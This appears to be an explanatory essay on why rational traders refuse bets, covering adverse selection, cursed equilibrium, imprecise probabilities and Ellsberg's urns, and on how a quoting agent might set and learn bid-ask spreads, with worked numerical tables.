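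The answer changes once each side considers when the other would refuse. In situation 1, the seller knows the event is likely and refuses. A buyer who has learned "1 or 2" can therefore buy only in situation 2, when the ticket is worth 25 cents, and should refuse. The buyer also refuses in situation 5, so a seller who has learned "4 or 5" can sell only in situation 4, when the ticket is worth 75 cents, and should refuse too. Both therefore accept only in situation 3. The ticket is then worth 50 cents, so neither side gains by trading, and they won't trade if they dislike risk even slightly.

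According to Milgrom and Stokey, the economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Prices can still move when nobody trades. When the market reopens after the news, the price change can reveal the traders' combined information. In this model, a grain trader with a private report on the crop should go by the price change and ignore the report, because the price change already reflects anything the report could add.

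### What makes a willing counterparty safer

Given the theorem, an agent can usefully ask why any counterparty would want the trade if they had no special information. A good answer makes it less likely that they know something the agent doesn't. Someone who is moving abroad, for example, has to sell their van whether or not it runs well.

The company game shows how much such needs matter. Suppose 20% of owners need cash and will accept any bid, whatever the company is worth. At a bid of $50, the buyer gains $25 on average from these owners, which adds $5 to its expected profit. The other 80% accept half the time, and the buyer loses $12.50 on average when they do, which cancels the $5. The break-even bid is therefore $50, compared with zero if there were no needy owners. The buyer needs a reasonable estimate of how common each kind of owner is, but it doesn't have to know which kind it is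 facing.

People may also trade because they started with different opinions and have not yet bet on them. If one trader thinks rain is likelier than another does, and neither has private evidence, both can accept a bet while understanding why the other is willing. The remaining possibility is that one of them is making a mistake. The other can profit from it, but each may think the other is the one who is mistaken.

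### When both sides have private evidence

Real traders often have both different opinions and private evidence. Morris models how they should bet, and uses the same model to explain why people dislike betting on unknown probabilities. An outsider sets the price of a ticket, so neither trader can learn anything from the price. The buyer and seller then decide at the same time whether to accept, and they trade only if both do. Each knows the other's prior odds, which are the odds the other gave the event before seeing any private evidence.

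Each side then sees a private signal s between 0 and 1. The signal has a density of 2s if the event will happen and 2(1−s) if it won't, so high signals are more common when it will. A signal of s therefore multiplies a person's odds by s/(1−s). A signal of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and one of 0.75 triples them.

In equilibrium, the buyer accepts only with a signal of at least some cut-off H, and the seller only with a signal of at most some cut-off L. The seller's acceptance shows the buyer that the seller's signal was L or lower, which multiplies the buyer's odds by L/(2−L). In the same way, the buyer's acceptance multiplies the seller's odds by (1+H)/(1−H). Someone whose signal is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, which gives two conditions:

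buyer's prior odds × H/(1−H) × L/(2−L) = price odds

seller's prior odds × L/(1−L) × (1+H)/(1−H) = price odds

Dividing the buyer's condition by the seller's gives:

buyer's prior odds / seller's prior odds = (1 + 1/H) × (1 + 1/(1−L))

If any betting takes place, H is below 1 and L is above 0. Each bracket on the right is then greater than 2, so the buyer's prior odds must be more than four times the seller's. Two people with priors of 65% and 35% differ by a factor of about 3.4 in odds, so in this model they will never bet with each other, whatever the price and whatever they privately learn.

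Morris gives an example in which a ticket is priced at 50 cents and the buyer and seller have prior odds of 3 and 1/3 (probabilities of 75% and 25%), a factor of nine apart. If both ignored what the other's acceptance meant, the buyer would accept with any signal above 0.25 and the seller with any signal below 0.75, and they would trade about 53% of the time. When both allow for it, both cut-offs are 0.5 and they trade about 19% of the time.

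The same equations give the highest price this buyer should pay after each signal.

| Buyer's signal | Buyer's own probability | Highest price the buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | 4.5 cents |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50 cents |
| 0.7 | 87.5% | 76 cents |
| 0.9 | 96% | 93 cents |

The gap is widest when the buyer's own evidence is unfavourable. A buyer who thinks the event has a 56% chance should refuse to pay even 10 cents, because a seller who accepts that price must have seen strong evidence against it. The buyer should also refuse to sell to the same person at any price, because that person started out thinking the event unlikely and would buy only after seeing strong evidence for it.

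Morris finds that, under some further conditions, better information on either side widens the range of prices at which a person won't bet. An agent that improves its own evidence may therefore find it harder to trade, because counterparties who know about the improvement become more cautious. When they do still accept, their acceptance is stronger evidence that the trade is bad for the agent.

The factor of four is specific to this pattern of signals. In Morris's general model, people with the same prior never bet, and those whose priors differ enough may bet regardless of what they learn, as long as no signal is strong enough to overturn the difference. There is also always an equilibrium in which both people refuse every bet because each expects the other to refuse. Morris assumes people play the equilibrium with the most betting.

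### When a better price is worse

With smoothly varying signals like these, a buyer who accepts one price will also accept any lower price. Morris shows that this can fail with only a few possible signals. Suppose the buyer's prior probability is 5/6 and the seller's is 1/2. Each sees either a good or a bad signal, which is right two times in three, so a good signal doubles a person's odds and a bad one halves them. The buyer has seen a bad signal.

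| Price | When the seller accepts | Value of the ticket to the buyer if the seller accepts | Does the buyer accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | after either signal | 71.4 cents | yes |
| 60 cents | only after a bad signal | 55.6 cents | no |
| 55 cents | only after a bad signal | 55.6 cents | yes |

At 70 cents, the seller would accept after either signal, so the buyer learns nothing from acceptance. Below 66.7 cents, a seller who has seen a good signal refuses, so one who accepts must have seen a bad signal. This reduces the ticket's value to the buyer by nearly 16 cents, much more than the saving on the price. The buyer becomes willing again only when the price falls to 55.6 cents. No single bid can describe this behaviour, because the buyer accepts 70 and 55 cents but refuses 60.

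Morris shows that for any finite set of signals, some pair of priors produces this problem. To rule it out, he has to assume that the counterparty's signals vary smoothly enough that a slightly better price for the buyer shifts the seller's cut-off only slightly, and the resulting bad news is smaller than the improvement in price. But real evidence is often discrete. A supplier either has or hasn't seen the result of a safety test, and a small change in price may be enough to drive away every supplier whose product passed. An agent bargaining with such a supplier can't assume that a more favourable price is a safer one.

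### People who ignore what acceptance means

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who neglect this reasoning. A cursed player correctly predicts how often others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ measures this neglect on a scale from 0 (the player reasons correctly) to 1 (the player infers nothing from what others do).

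In Eyster and Rabin's example, a used car costs $1,000 and is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to the buyer. The owner will sell only a lemon, but a buyer with neglect χ thinks a car on sale has a χ/2 chance of being good and values it at $1,500χ. If χ is more than two thirds, the buyer pays $1,000 for a worthless car. Two cursed people can also both want to bet with each other in cases where, by the no-trade theorem, they shouldn't. Using data from a range of experiments, Eyster and Rabin found that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than correct reasoning in all but one condition of one experiment.

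Cursed equilibrium assumes that people know how often others accept but don't notice what acceptance implies. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, find this combination odd, since someone with enough experience to predict other people's behaviour should also have noticed their own losses. Their theory keeps the neglect but doesn't require accurate predictions. A player can hold any belief about what others will do, as long as the others' actions would make sense to people who reason in the same way. They calculate the theory's predictions by repeatedly deleting actions that no such belief could justify.

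In the company game, both theories predict the same bids if the neglect is complete. In the original version, with values between $0 and $100, a fully cursed buyer expects the company to be worth $75 no matter how low a bid the seller accepts, so the buyer maximises b × (75 − b) and bids $37.50. Actual bids were higher, mostly between $50 and $75, so these buyers must also have been making some other mistake.

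Cohen and Li also compare the theories with an experiment by Holt and Sherman, who used a computer as the seller and varied the range of values.

| Value to the seller | Correct bid | Fully cursed bid | What people bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | above the cursed bid |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | below the cursed bid |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | close to both |

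When values run from $0.50 to $1.00, cursed buyers bid too little because they consider the higher price of a higher bid but not the better companies it would bring in. An agent that always shaded its bids down to correct for the winner's curse would do worse here. An agent needs to work out what it would be buying at each price.

Auctions give similar results. Avery and Kagel had two bidders compete for a prize worth the sum of two numbers between 1 and 4, and showed each bidder one of the numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. A fully cursed bidder adds 2.5, the average of the unseen number, to their own number x. In the standard equilibrium, each bidder bids 2x. If both are cursed, the winner's average profit is half what it is in that equilibrium. Inexperienced bidders' bids followed the line 1.13x + 2.64, which was statistically indistinguishable from the cursed prediction.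 Experienced bidders' bids were a little closer to the equilibrium, at 1.34x + 1.99.

A betting experiment by Søvik gives more mixed evidence. As in Milgrom and Stokey's example, each player had partial information, and a chain of reasoning ruled out profitable betting, but many people still bet. In the main version, however, a player lost nothing by offering a bet that the other side refused, so careful reasoners could also have offered one. When Søvik made such an offer cost the player a small sure payment, betting fell by 20 to 27 percentage points among players whose information made a bet look attractive. Some of the betting in the main version may therefore have been reasonable because offers were free.

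Professional experience doesn't always help. Construction managers who regularly bid for contracts did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The researchers thought the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked in their industry but not in an unfamiliar setting. Cohen and Li report that the winner's curse fades only in bidders with a lot of practice.

People have this difficulty even when there is no other person to think about. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) turned the company game into a choice for one person, with a card in place of the seller. According to Cohen and Li, people still bid too much, but most of the overbidding disappeared when a simplified version presented the choice as one between explicit lotteries. The lotteries stated what each bid would win and how often, so people no longer had to work out which companies they would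 end up buying.

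## Does a wide spread express confusion or caution about the other side?

In Morris's betting model, each person has one probability for the event but still refuses to bet at a range of prices, because of what the other side may know. Many statisticians and philosophers instead explain such a range by saying that a belief can be too vague to fix a single price. An agent that quotes 0.30 bid and 0.70 ask could have either reason. If its belief is vague, it needs more evidence about the event, but if it is being cautious, it needs counterparties who are less likely to know more than it does.

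### Belief as a set of probabilities

De Finetti assumed that anyone who won't buy a ticket at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961 and let the two prices differ. Peter Walley developed the idea into a full theory in 1991.

The agent represents its belief with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, rather than a single distribution. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any distribution in the set assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. The agent will buy a ticket for up to the lower probability and sell one for no less than the upper probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. The agent trades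 only at prices every committee member would accept.

*Imprecise Probability Trees* (de Cooman and Hermans, 2008) gives the example of a ball drawn from an urn of red, green and blue balls, where a bettor will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket on any one colour. Her credal set contains every distribution that gives each colour at least 25%. Red can't be more than 50% likely, because green and blue need 25% each, so she will sell a red ticket for 50 cents.

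| Ticket | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| Red or green | 50 cents | 75 cents |
| Red, once she learns the ball isn't blue | 33.3 cents | 66.7 cents |

The last row has a wider spread than the first, even though she has learned something. Red could be anywhere from half to twice as likely as green, so its probability ranges from one third to two thirds.

Nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices. If she buys one ticket on each colour, she pays 75 cents and collects $1. If she sells one of each, she takes in $1.50 and pays out $1. More generally, in Walley's theory, if an agent accepts every certain gain, refuses every certain loss, and accepts any sum or multiple of bets it already accepts, then its highest buying prices are the lower probabilities of some credal set. But more than one set can produce the same prices, so the quotes don't fully determine the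 belief behind them.

The main argument for credal sets is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent might give heads a probability of 0.5 because it watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, or because it knows nothing about the coin. With credal sets, the agent can give the first coin a narrow range around 0.5 and the unknown coin a range of 0 to 1. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives another example, in which a man on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to assign any exact probability to the next object being toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more natural.

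Defenders of single probabilities reply that the coins differ in how much the agent learns from a new flip. If the agent starts with every possible bias of the unknown coin equally likely, one head raises its probability of another from 0.5 to 0.67. One more head from the studied coin raises the probability for that coin only to about 0.505. But this difference gives the agent no reason to quote different prices for the two coins today.

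An agent with very vague beliefs also has trouble learning. Suppose its range for rain is 0.1 to 0.9, and it reads a forecast that is nine times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Its new range is 0.50 to 0.99. A range of 0 to 1 would stay 0 to 1, because it includes probabilities so close to zero that the forecast barely moves them. An agent that represented ignorance this way would quote "0 at 100" however many forecasts it read.

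### One probability and a cautious quote

Suppose an agent values two tickets at 50 cents each. One pays if the next toss of a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays if an obscure nineteenth-century mayor was born in the first half of the year. Nobody can know how the coin will land, but a customer may have looked up the mayor. If the agent thinks 60% of possible customers have done so, the break-even formula gives a bid of 20 cents and an ask of 80 cents. For the coin, the informed share is zero, so both prices are 50 cents.

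The agent's belief about the mayor's birthday needn't be vague, since about half of all birthdays fall in each half of the year. Elga makes a similar point about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. You have very little evidence, but your probability should clearly be close to 50%. Nobody else knows the answer either, so a dealer could safely quote a narrow spread on it.

The two explanations therefore predict different spreads in some cases.

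| Event | Counterparty | Spread if it comes from vague belief | Spread if it comes from caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin lands heads | anyone | none | none |
| The mayor's birthday | a local historian | little or none | wide |
| The next object is toothpaste | another passer-by | wide | narrow |
| The next object is toothpaste | the man with the bag | wide | wide |

Confusion gives an agent a reason for caution, because an agent that knows little is more likely to meet people who know more. Suppose an agent gives a football team a 50% chance without having read the team news, and 60% of its customers have read it. If the news picks the right result 75% of the time, the effective informed share is 0.6 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.3, and the agent should quote 0.35 and 0.65. Once the agent has read the news, its probability moves to 0.75 or 0.25, and it no longer needs a spread against those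 customers.

Morris argues that this connection holds almost by definition. He borrows Borel's account of a "true" probability as the one shared by the best-informed people. If you don't know the true probability, you lack information that someone else could use to profit from betting with you. In his example, you know that a dime has a 50% chance of landing heads. But if someone might have invented a machine that measures a coin's exact bias, you would no longer claim to know the true probability, even if your best estimate was still 50%.

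The two approaches can agree closely. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain 25% or 50% red balls, customers may know which, and a ticket pays $1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red. An agent that uses the credal set from 0.25 to 0.50 bids 25 cents for the ticket and asks 50. An agent with a single probability values the ticket at 37.5 cents and sets its bid and ask according to how many customers know the urn's composition.

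| Customers who know the composition | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Half | 31.25 cents | 43.75 cents |
| All | 25 cents | 50 cents |

A credal set protects an agent from people who know which of its distributions is right, but not from people who know the outcome. The credal quotes are the ones a cautious agent would post if every customer knew what was in the urn. They are wider than necessary if only some customers know, and too narrow if a customer may have seen the ball, since someone who has seen it can pay 50 cents for a ticket that is certain to return $1.

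### The spread as a measure of adversariality

Gietelink Oldenziel connects the two explanations in *Imprecise Probability I*. He defines the bid-ask spread as the gap between upper and lower probability, and claims that it measures "adversariality", or how far other people may be working against you. He notes that the spread on a company's shares widens around its earnings call, when traders expect private information to reach the market.

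His most useful example is selective reporting. Suppose an adversary will show you that an event has happened, but will make sure the question never resolves if it hasn't. Gietelink Oldenziel concludes that you should buy tickets on the event and sell tickets against it. The reason is clearest if unresolved bets are refunded. Say a company will announce that a drug trial succeeded, but will never mention a failure. Success may be only 30% likely, but bets stand only when the trial succeeds, so an agent that sells success tickets at 30 cents loses 70 cents on each one that isn't refunded.

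The ticket is worth 30 cents if the company reports honestly and $1 if it doesn't. An agent that doesn't know which is true and treats these values as the ends of a credal set will bid 0.30 and ask 1.00. An agent with a single probability can combine them. If it gives honest reporting a 50% chance, it expects bets to stand 65% of the time and the trial to succeed 30% of the time, so the ticket is worth 30/65 of a dollar, or about 46 cents. It needs a spread around that price only if some customers know more than it does about how the company reports or how the trial went.

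The example suggests that Gietelink Oldenziel's claim is true of only some spreads. An agent may use a wide credal set because an opponent could choose, or know, which distribution is correct. But it may also use one for a coin of unknown bias when there is no opponent, and then the spread measures only how little the agent knows.

He also suggests that vague beliefs could explain why people predict that an event will happen sooner when asked for the year by which it has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening than when asked for its probability within 10, 20 or 50 years. Someone with a credal set might answer the first question with the earliest date that any distribution in the set allows, and the second with the lowest probability that any of them gives. If he is right, vagueness affects people's answers even when nobody can bet against them.

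Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents associated with Vanessa Kosoy, generalises credal sets and uses worst-case reasoning. The agent finds each action's lowest expected result over all the possibilities it allows for, then picks the action for which that result is highest. For a ticket, this rule gives Walley's prices. Buying at 20 cents has a positive expected gain in the worst case only if the lower probability is above 0.20, and selling at 80 cents only if the upper probability is below 0.80. The agent acts as if an opponent will choose the distribution after seeing its trade, whether or not such an opponent exists. *If I assign a probability p to an event and my friend*, a note on how people with different probabilities should bet, likewise treats offering a price as expressing a belief that nobody can exploit you at that price.

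### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment is the best-known evidence that people dislike vague probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You choose an urn and a colour, and you win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

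No single probability for the second urn can justify this preference. If red is less than 50% likely, black is more than 50% likely, so at least one bet on the second urn must be as good as a bet on the first. A credal set can justify the preference if bets are judged by their worst-case value. If the range for red runs from 0 to 1, so does the range for black, and either bet on the second urn is worth zero in the worst case, compared with $50 for a bet on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many experimental subjects make choices of this kind, although some experiments suggest they are less common than researchers usually assume.

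Morris points out that caution about other people can't explain the usual choices, because you can pick either colour from either urn. The person running the experiment may know what is in the second urn, but you can't learn anything about it from the list of choices. You would have reason to be cautious if someone offered to sell you a bet on red from the second urn, because they may know that it contains few red balls.

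Morris suggests that people are misapplying a sensible habit. Someone who asks for odds at which you would bet either way is usually about to exploit you, so people learn to avoid such bets, even when the danger is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar explanation to Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009). Morris adds that genuine dislike of vague probabilities may rarely be needed to explain economic behaviour, because economic decisions usually involve someone better informed who stands to gain. Even an entrepreneur with a new idea, who seems to be betting against nature, has to wonder why nobody else has tried it.

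Truman Bewley, an economist who developed a theory of vague beliefs, had already rejected suspicion as the reason people with different opinions don't bet with each other. In a passage that Morris quotes, he found this explanation hard to reconcile with the fact that people "usually seem very fond of their own decisions". The overbidding in the company game supports him somewhat, since it would be surprising if people who weren't suspicious enough of a seller were too suspicious of an urn. But habitual suspicion doesn't require careful reasoning about the other side, so an odd bet on an unknown urn may trigger it when an ordinary-looking purchase doesn't.

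### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga thinks perfectly rational agents never have vague beliefs. In his argument, you know in advance that you will receive two offers, one right after the other, with no new evidence in between. You care only about money, and each extra dollar matters as much to you as the last.

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

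Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Bet A is the same as selling 25 rain tickets at 60 cents each, and bet B is the same as buying 25 at 40 cents each. An agent with a single probability will always accept at least one, because any probability is below 0.6 or above 0.4. But an agent with a range of 10% to 80% bids 10 cents and asks 80, so if it judges each offer separately, it refuses both and gives up a certain $5.

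A cautious agent with one probability doesn't have this problem. It knew that both offers were coming, so it learns nothing about the weather from either. It would have more reason to be suspicious if a stranger who might have seen a forecast had chosen to make only one of them.

Elga rejects several rules that might make vague beliefs defensible. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of its range, 45%. But if its evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability, it is also too thin to justify valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45. The agent could narrow its range after each choice so that later choices fit. But then someone who put on a raincoat for no particular reason would have to become more confident of rain. Finally, the agent could plan to accept B if it refuses A, or treat refusing both as an irrational sequence. Elga objects that B's possible payoffs are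 the same whether or not the agent was offered A, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that one rule survives his argument, because an agent that uses worst-case reasoning will take both bets if it thinks ahead. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich defended vague beliefs with rules of this kind. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the numbers for a range of 10% to 80%.

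| Choice on bet A | Worst expected total if it then accepts B | Worst expected total if it then refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | $5.00 | −$5.00 |
| Refuses | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent can see that it will accept B if and only if it accepts A. Its choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so it accepts both, even though it would refuse either alone.

A drawback of the worst-case rule is that the agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can be adapted into an example. You know nothing about whether some statement is true. Someone writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They hide which side is heads and toss the coin. Before you look, heads is exactly 50% likely. If you then see the statement facing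 up, the coin has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your range for heads becomes as wide as your range for the statement, 0 to 1. The same happens if you see the denial.

Suppose you can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 on heads. Before looking, you expect to gain 10 cents. After looking, you would refuse because the worst case is a loss of 40 cents. You should therefore pay up to 10 cents not to look. An agent that gave the statement a single probability of 50% would still value the ticket at 50 cents after looking. It would hesitate only if the seller might know whether the statement was true.

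Mahtani objects to the worst-case defence for a different reason. The defence works only if the agent can predict its own response to bet B, and she argues that people with vague beliefs can't. Someone unsure whether it will rain at midday on a distant New Year's Day might at ten o'clock pay 45 cents for a ticket on rain, then refuse the same ticket five minutes later, though nothing has changed. This objection is weaker against an agent whose software sets its quotes by a known formula than against a language model that gives different answers to the same question.

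Other defenders argue that refusing both bets isn't irrational. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent could use one permissible probability for the first choice and another for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a problem with sequences of choices doesn't show that vague belief is a mistake, since similar problems arise whenever someone can't rank two goods. But an agent whose job is to quote prices has a practical reason to avoid giving up the $5. It can keep a wide spread on single trades and still check whether the available offers together guarantee a gain.

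### Letting chance choose the side

To find out whether a particular spread expresses confusion or caution, one could take away the counterparty's choice of whether to trade. The agent writes down the highest price at which it would buy a ticket (its bid) and the lowest at which it would sell one (its ask). A neutral party then randomly picks a price and whether the agent buys or sells. If the agent is to buy at or below its bid, or sell at or above its ask, the trade goes ahead at that price and the counterparty has to accept it. The agent therefore learns nothing from the trade about what the counterparty knows.

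A purely cautious agent should bring its bid and ask together, while an agent with a vague belief should keep them apart. Here are three agents that would all normally quote a bid of 0.20 and an ask of 0.80 on the mayor's birthday.

| Agent | Bid and ask when chance picks the side |
|---|---|
| One probability of 0.5, and cautious | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Vague, with a range of 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
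| Vague, with a range of 0.35 to 0.65, and cautious | 0.35 and 0.65 |

The agent's prices must apply after it learns which side it is on. If it had to commit before its side was drawn, even a vague agent could accept a price of 50 cents, because its expected gains and losses as buyer and seller would cancel out under every distribution. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to name for Ellsberg's second urn has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

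The test doesn't separate caution from a markup. With a random price, an agent that asks for more than it needs would only miss profitable trades, so a markup should disappear along with the caution. Risk aversion could keep the prices apart even without vague beliefs. Repeating the test with a fair coin would help measure the effect of risk aversion, because a spread on the coin can't come from vague beliefs about its chances.

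Habit is harder to rule out as the cause of a wide spread. If Morris is right about Ellsberg's urns, an agent might keep its spread wide after chance has replaced the opponent because wide spreads have usually worked well for it. He suggests testing whether people choose differently between the urns when the experiment puts more or less emphasis on what the experimenter stands to gain. A similar test could have an agent quote on the mayor to some counterparties who have read his biography and some who haven't, while chance still picks the side. A spread that comes from a vague belief about the mayor should be the same for both groups, but a habit of suspicion might make it wider for those who have read the book.

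## How wide should the spread be when the agent does not know whom it faces?

An agent needs to know the informed share μ to set break-even quotes. It usually has to guess μ, then correct the guess based on its trades.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose again that an agent gives each of 1,000 separate events a probability of 0.6 and serves one customer on each. 20% of the customers know the outcome, but the agent may underestimate or overestimate that share.

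| Share the agent assumes | Bid | Ask | Average result per ticket bought | Average result per ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.1 cents | 64.7 cents | −5.1 cents | −4.5 cents | −$48 |
| 20% | 50.0 cents | 69.2 cents | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 30% | 44.7 cents | 73.6 cents | +5.3 cents | +4.4 cents | +$48 |

The table makes guessing high look better than it is, because it assumes that uninformed customers will pay any price. Some will find 73.6 cents too much. If the number of uninformed customers falls from 800 to 467, the informed share really is 30% and the agent only breaks even. If all the uninformed customers leave, the agent loses 26.4 cents on every ticket it sells. If it responds to worse results by widening its spread again, it will drive away more of the uninformed customers it needs.

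Rivals make a high guess even riskier. As Nadkarni and colleagues point out, a competitor with a slightly better price takes the trade. If that competitor sells only a few tickets at a time, a customer who knows the outcome can buy them all and then buy more from the agent.

A spread that is too narrow is easier to notice than one that is too wide because it produces losses, though they take time to stand out. At an ask of 64.7 cents, the agent either gains 64.7 cents or loses 35.3 on each sale, so it needs about 420 sales before an average loss of 4.5 cents is twice its standard error. When the spread is too wide, customers leave without trading, and the agent doesn't find out what price they would have accepted.

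Being unsure about μ is not in itself a reason to quote wider. If the agent thinks 10% and 30% are equally likely, its next customer has a 20% chance of being informed, so the break-even quotes for that customer are 50 and 69.2 cents, the same as if it knew μ was 20%.

### Estimating the informed share from trades

The agent can estimate its break-even ask from the payout rate of settled tickets it sold, and its break-even bid from the payout rate of those it bought. If the agent is well calibrated and none of its customers are informed, about 60% of the tickets it sells on events with a probability of 0.6 will pay out, and so will about 60% of those it buys. If 20% of customers are informed, 69.2% of the tickets it sells will pay out, but only 50% of those it buys.

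Comparing the two rates also helps the agent tell informed customers from its own bad forecasts. If its probabilities are too low, both the tickets it sells and the tickets it buys will pay out too often. If its customers are informed, the tickets it sells will pay out too often and the tickets it buys too rarely. However, the estimate applies only to people who trade at the old prices, and a different spread may attract a different mix of customers.

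Other methods learn before tickets settle. In 2005, Sanmay Das wrote a learning program for a version of Glosten and Milgrom's market in which some traders see the asset's value imperfectly. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) describes programs in this line of work, which quote and learn like Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, keeping a probability for every value the asset might have. The quotes also serve as experiments, because what a program learns from a purchase depends on the price the buyer paid.

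Nadkarni and colleagues give a rule of this kind for a dealer who knows what fraction of customers are informed. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $49, $50 or $51, and 40% of customers know its value, while the rest buy or sell with equal probability. At an ask between $50 and $51, informed customers buy only if the share is worth $51. The next customer therefore buys with probability 70% if it is worth $51, and 30% otherwise. The share is worth $50.31 on average when a customer buys, so that is the break-even ask. By symmetry, the break-even bid is $49.69.

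If the next customer doesn't trade, the dealer learns even more. The share must be worth $50, because uninformed customers always trade in this model and informed ones would have traded if it were worth $49 or $51. A refusal to trade a ticket reveals less. Someone who knows the outcome will always want to trade, so a refusal shows only that the customer isn't certain of the outcome, or doesn't want the ticket enough to pay the spread.

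Nadkarni and colleagues use reinforcement learning for a dealer who doesn't know what share of traders are informed. The program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward, which they calculate from the trade history alone. In their simulations, it loses about as much as a program that can look up the true price. But they designed it for heavily traded assets whose prices move in small steps. An agent that sells six tickets on whether a supplier will deliver on time has far less to learn from and would have to combine its records from many similar events.

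### Guarantees without a model of the customers

*Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a program can do if it knows almost nothing about its customers. The paper measures the program's regret, which is how much more the best fixed bid and ask would have earned over the same period. In its model, the program posts a bid and an ask to one trader at a time. Each trader has a private valuation, and buys if it is above the ask or sells if it is below the bid. The program then learns the market price and immediately closes its position at that price. The model also covers a ticket that settles at $0 or $1 before the next customer arrives.

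The agent can also set its quotes as distances from a reference price that changes each round. If the reference is the agent's own probability, the agent's regret is the amount it lost by not using the best fixed margins around its forecasts.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a method whose total regret after T traders grows no faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, regret per trader falls from 0.1 after 1,000 traders to 0.01 after a million. No method with the same information can guarantee slower growth. The guarantee holds if traders' valuations are spread smoothly, so that a tiny change in price can't change the behaviour of a large group. It also holds without smoothness if every round follows the same random pattern and the traders are uninformed (their valuations are unrelated to the market price).

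If the traders may be informed and their valuations may bunch at particular prices, no method can guarantee that average regret will shrink. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues take this as support for practitioners' belief that uninformed traders are good for a dealer. In their setting, uninformed traders make it possible for the dealer to learn what to charge, and they also cover its losses to everyone else.

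A program can learn faster if it finds out what price would have satisfied the people who refused to trade. *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book* (Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026) uses this information to reduce the growth rate of regret to about √T, even if an opponent chooses the market prices. It starts from a method called Hedge, in which the program keeps a weight for each possible bid and each possible ask, and raises the weights of prices that would have earned more against the latest customer. The program then draws a bid and an ask at random, favouring those with high weights. If the bid is above the ask, it swaps them, which never reduces its profit.

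Vischi and colleagues assume that the program sees the true valuations of customers who refuse its price. If an agent instead asked those customers for their valuations, buyers hoping for a better price next time might understate them. Vischi and colleagues also prove that if an opponent chooses both the valuations and the market prices, no program can guarantee that its average regret will shrink, even if it sees every valuation afterward.

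The rates change again if a quote stays open until someone accepts it. The dealer may then earn more from a higher ask but wait longer for a buyer. *Regret Bounds for Market Making with Persistent Orders* (2026) shows that regret against the best fixed quote can grow as slowly as log T, which only doubles as T rises from 1,000 to a million rounds. Regret grows as √T against an ideal dealer who knows all future prices and picks a new quote each round.

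Low regret doesn't mean high profit. If almost all the customers are informed, the best fixed quote may be "0 at 100", and low regret then means only that the program didn't do much worse than an agent that never traded.

### What an agent charges when it has no rivals

Competition leads to break-even quotes, but an agent without competitors can earn more by widening its spread. *A Myersonian Framework for Optimal Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden, 2022) uses auction theory to derive the most profitable quotes. In its model, each customer has an estimate of what the asset is worth, and buys if that estimate is above the ask or sells if it is below the bid.

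In the main example, an agent with belief p that hears a customer's estimate moves its belief part of the way towards that estimate. It keeps weight λ on its old belief, where λ is 1 if customers know nothing and 0 if they know everything. A customer who is only just willing to pay the ask, A, has an estimate of A. After hearing it, the agent would value the ticket at λp + (1−λ)A, so it would expect to earn λ(A − p) on the sale.

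If the agent raises its ask slightly, it makes a little more from everyone who still buys but loses the customers who were only just willing. These effects balance when:

λ × (A − p) = (1 − F(A)) / f(A)

Here F(A) is the share of customers with estimates below A, and f(A) is the density of customers whose estimates are close to A.

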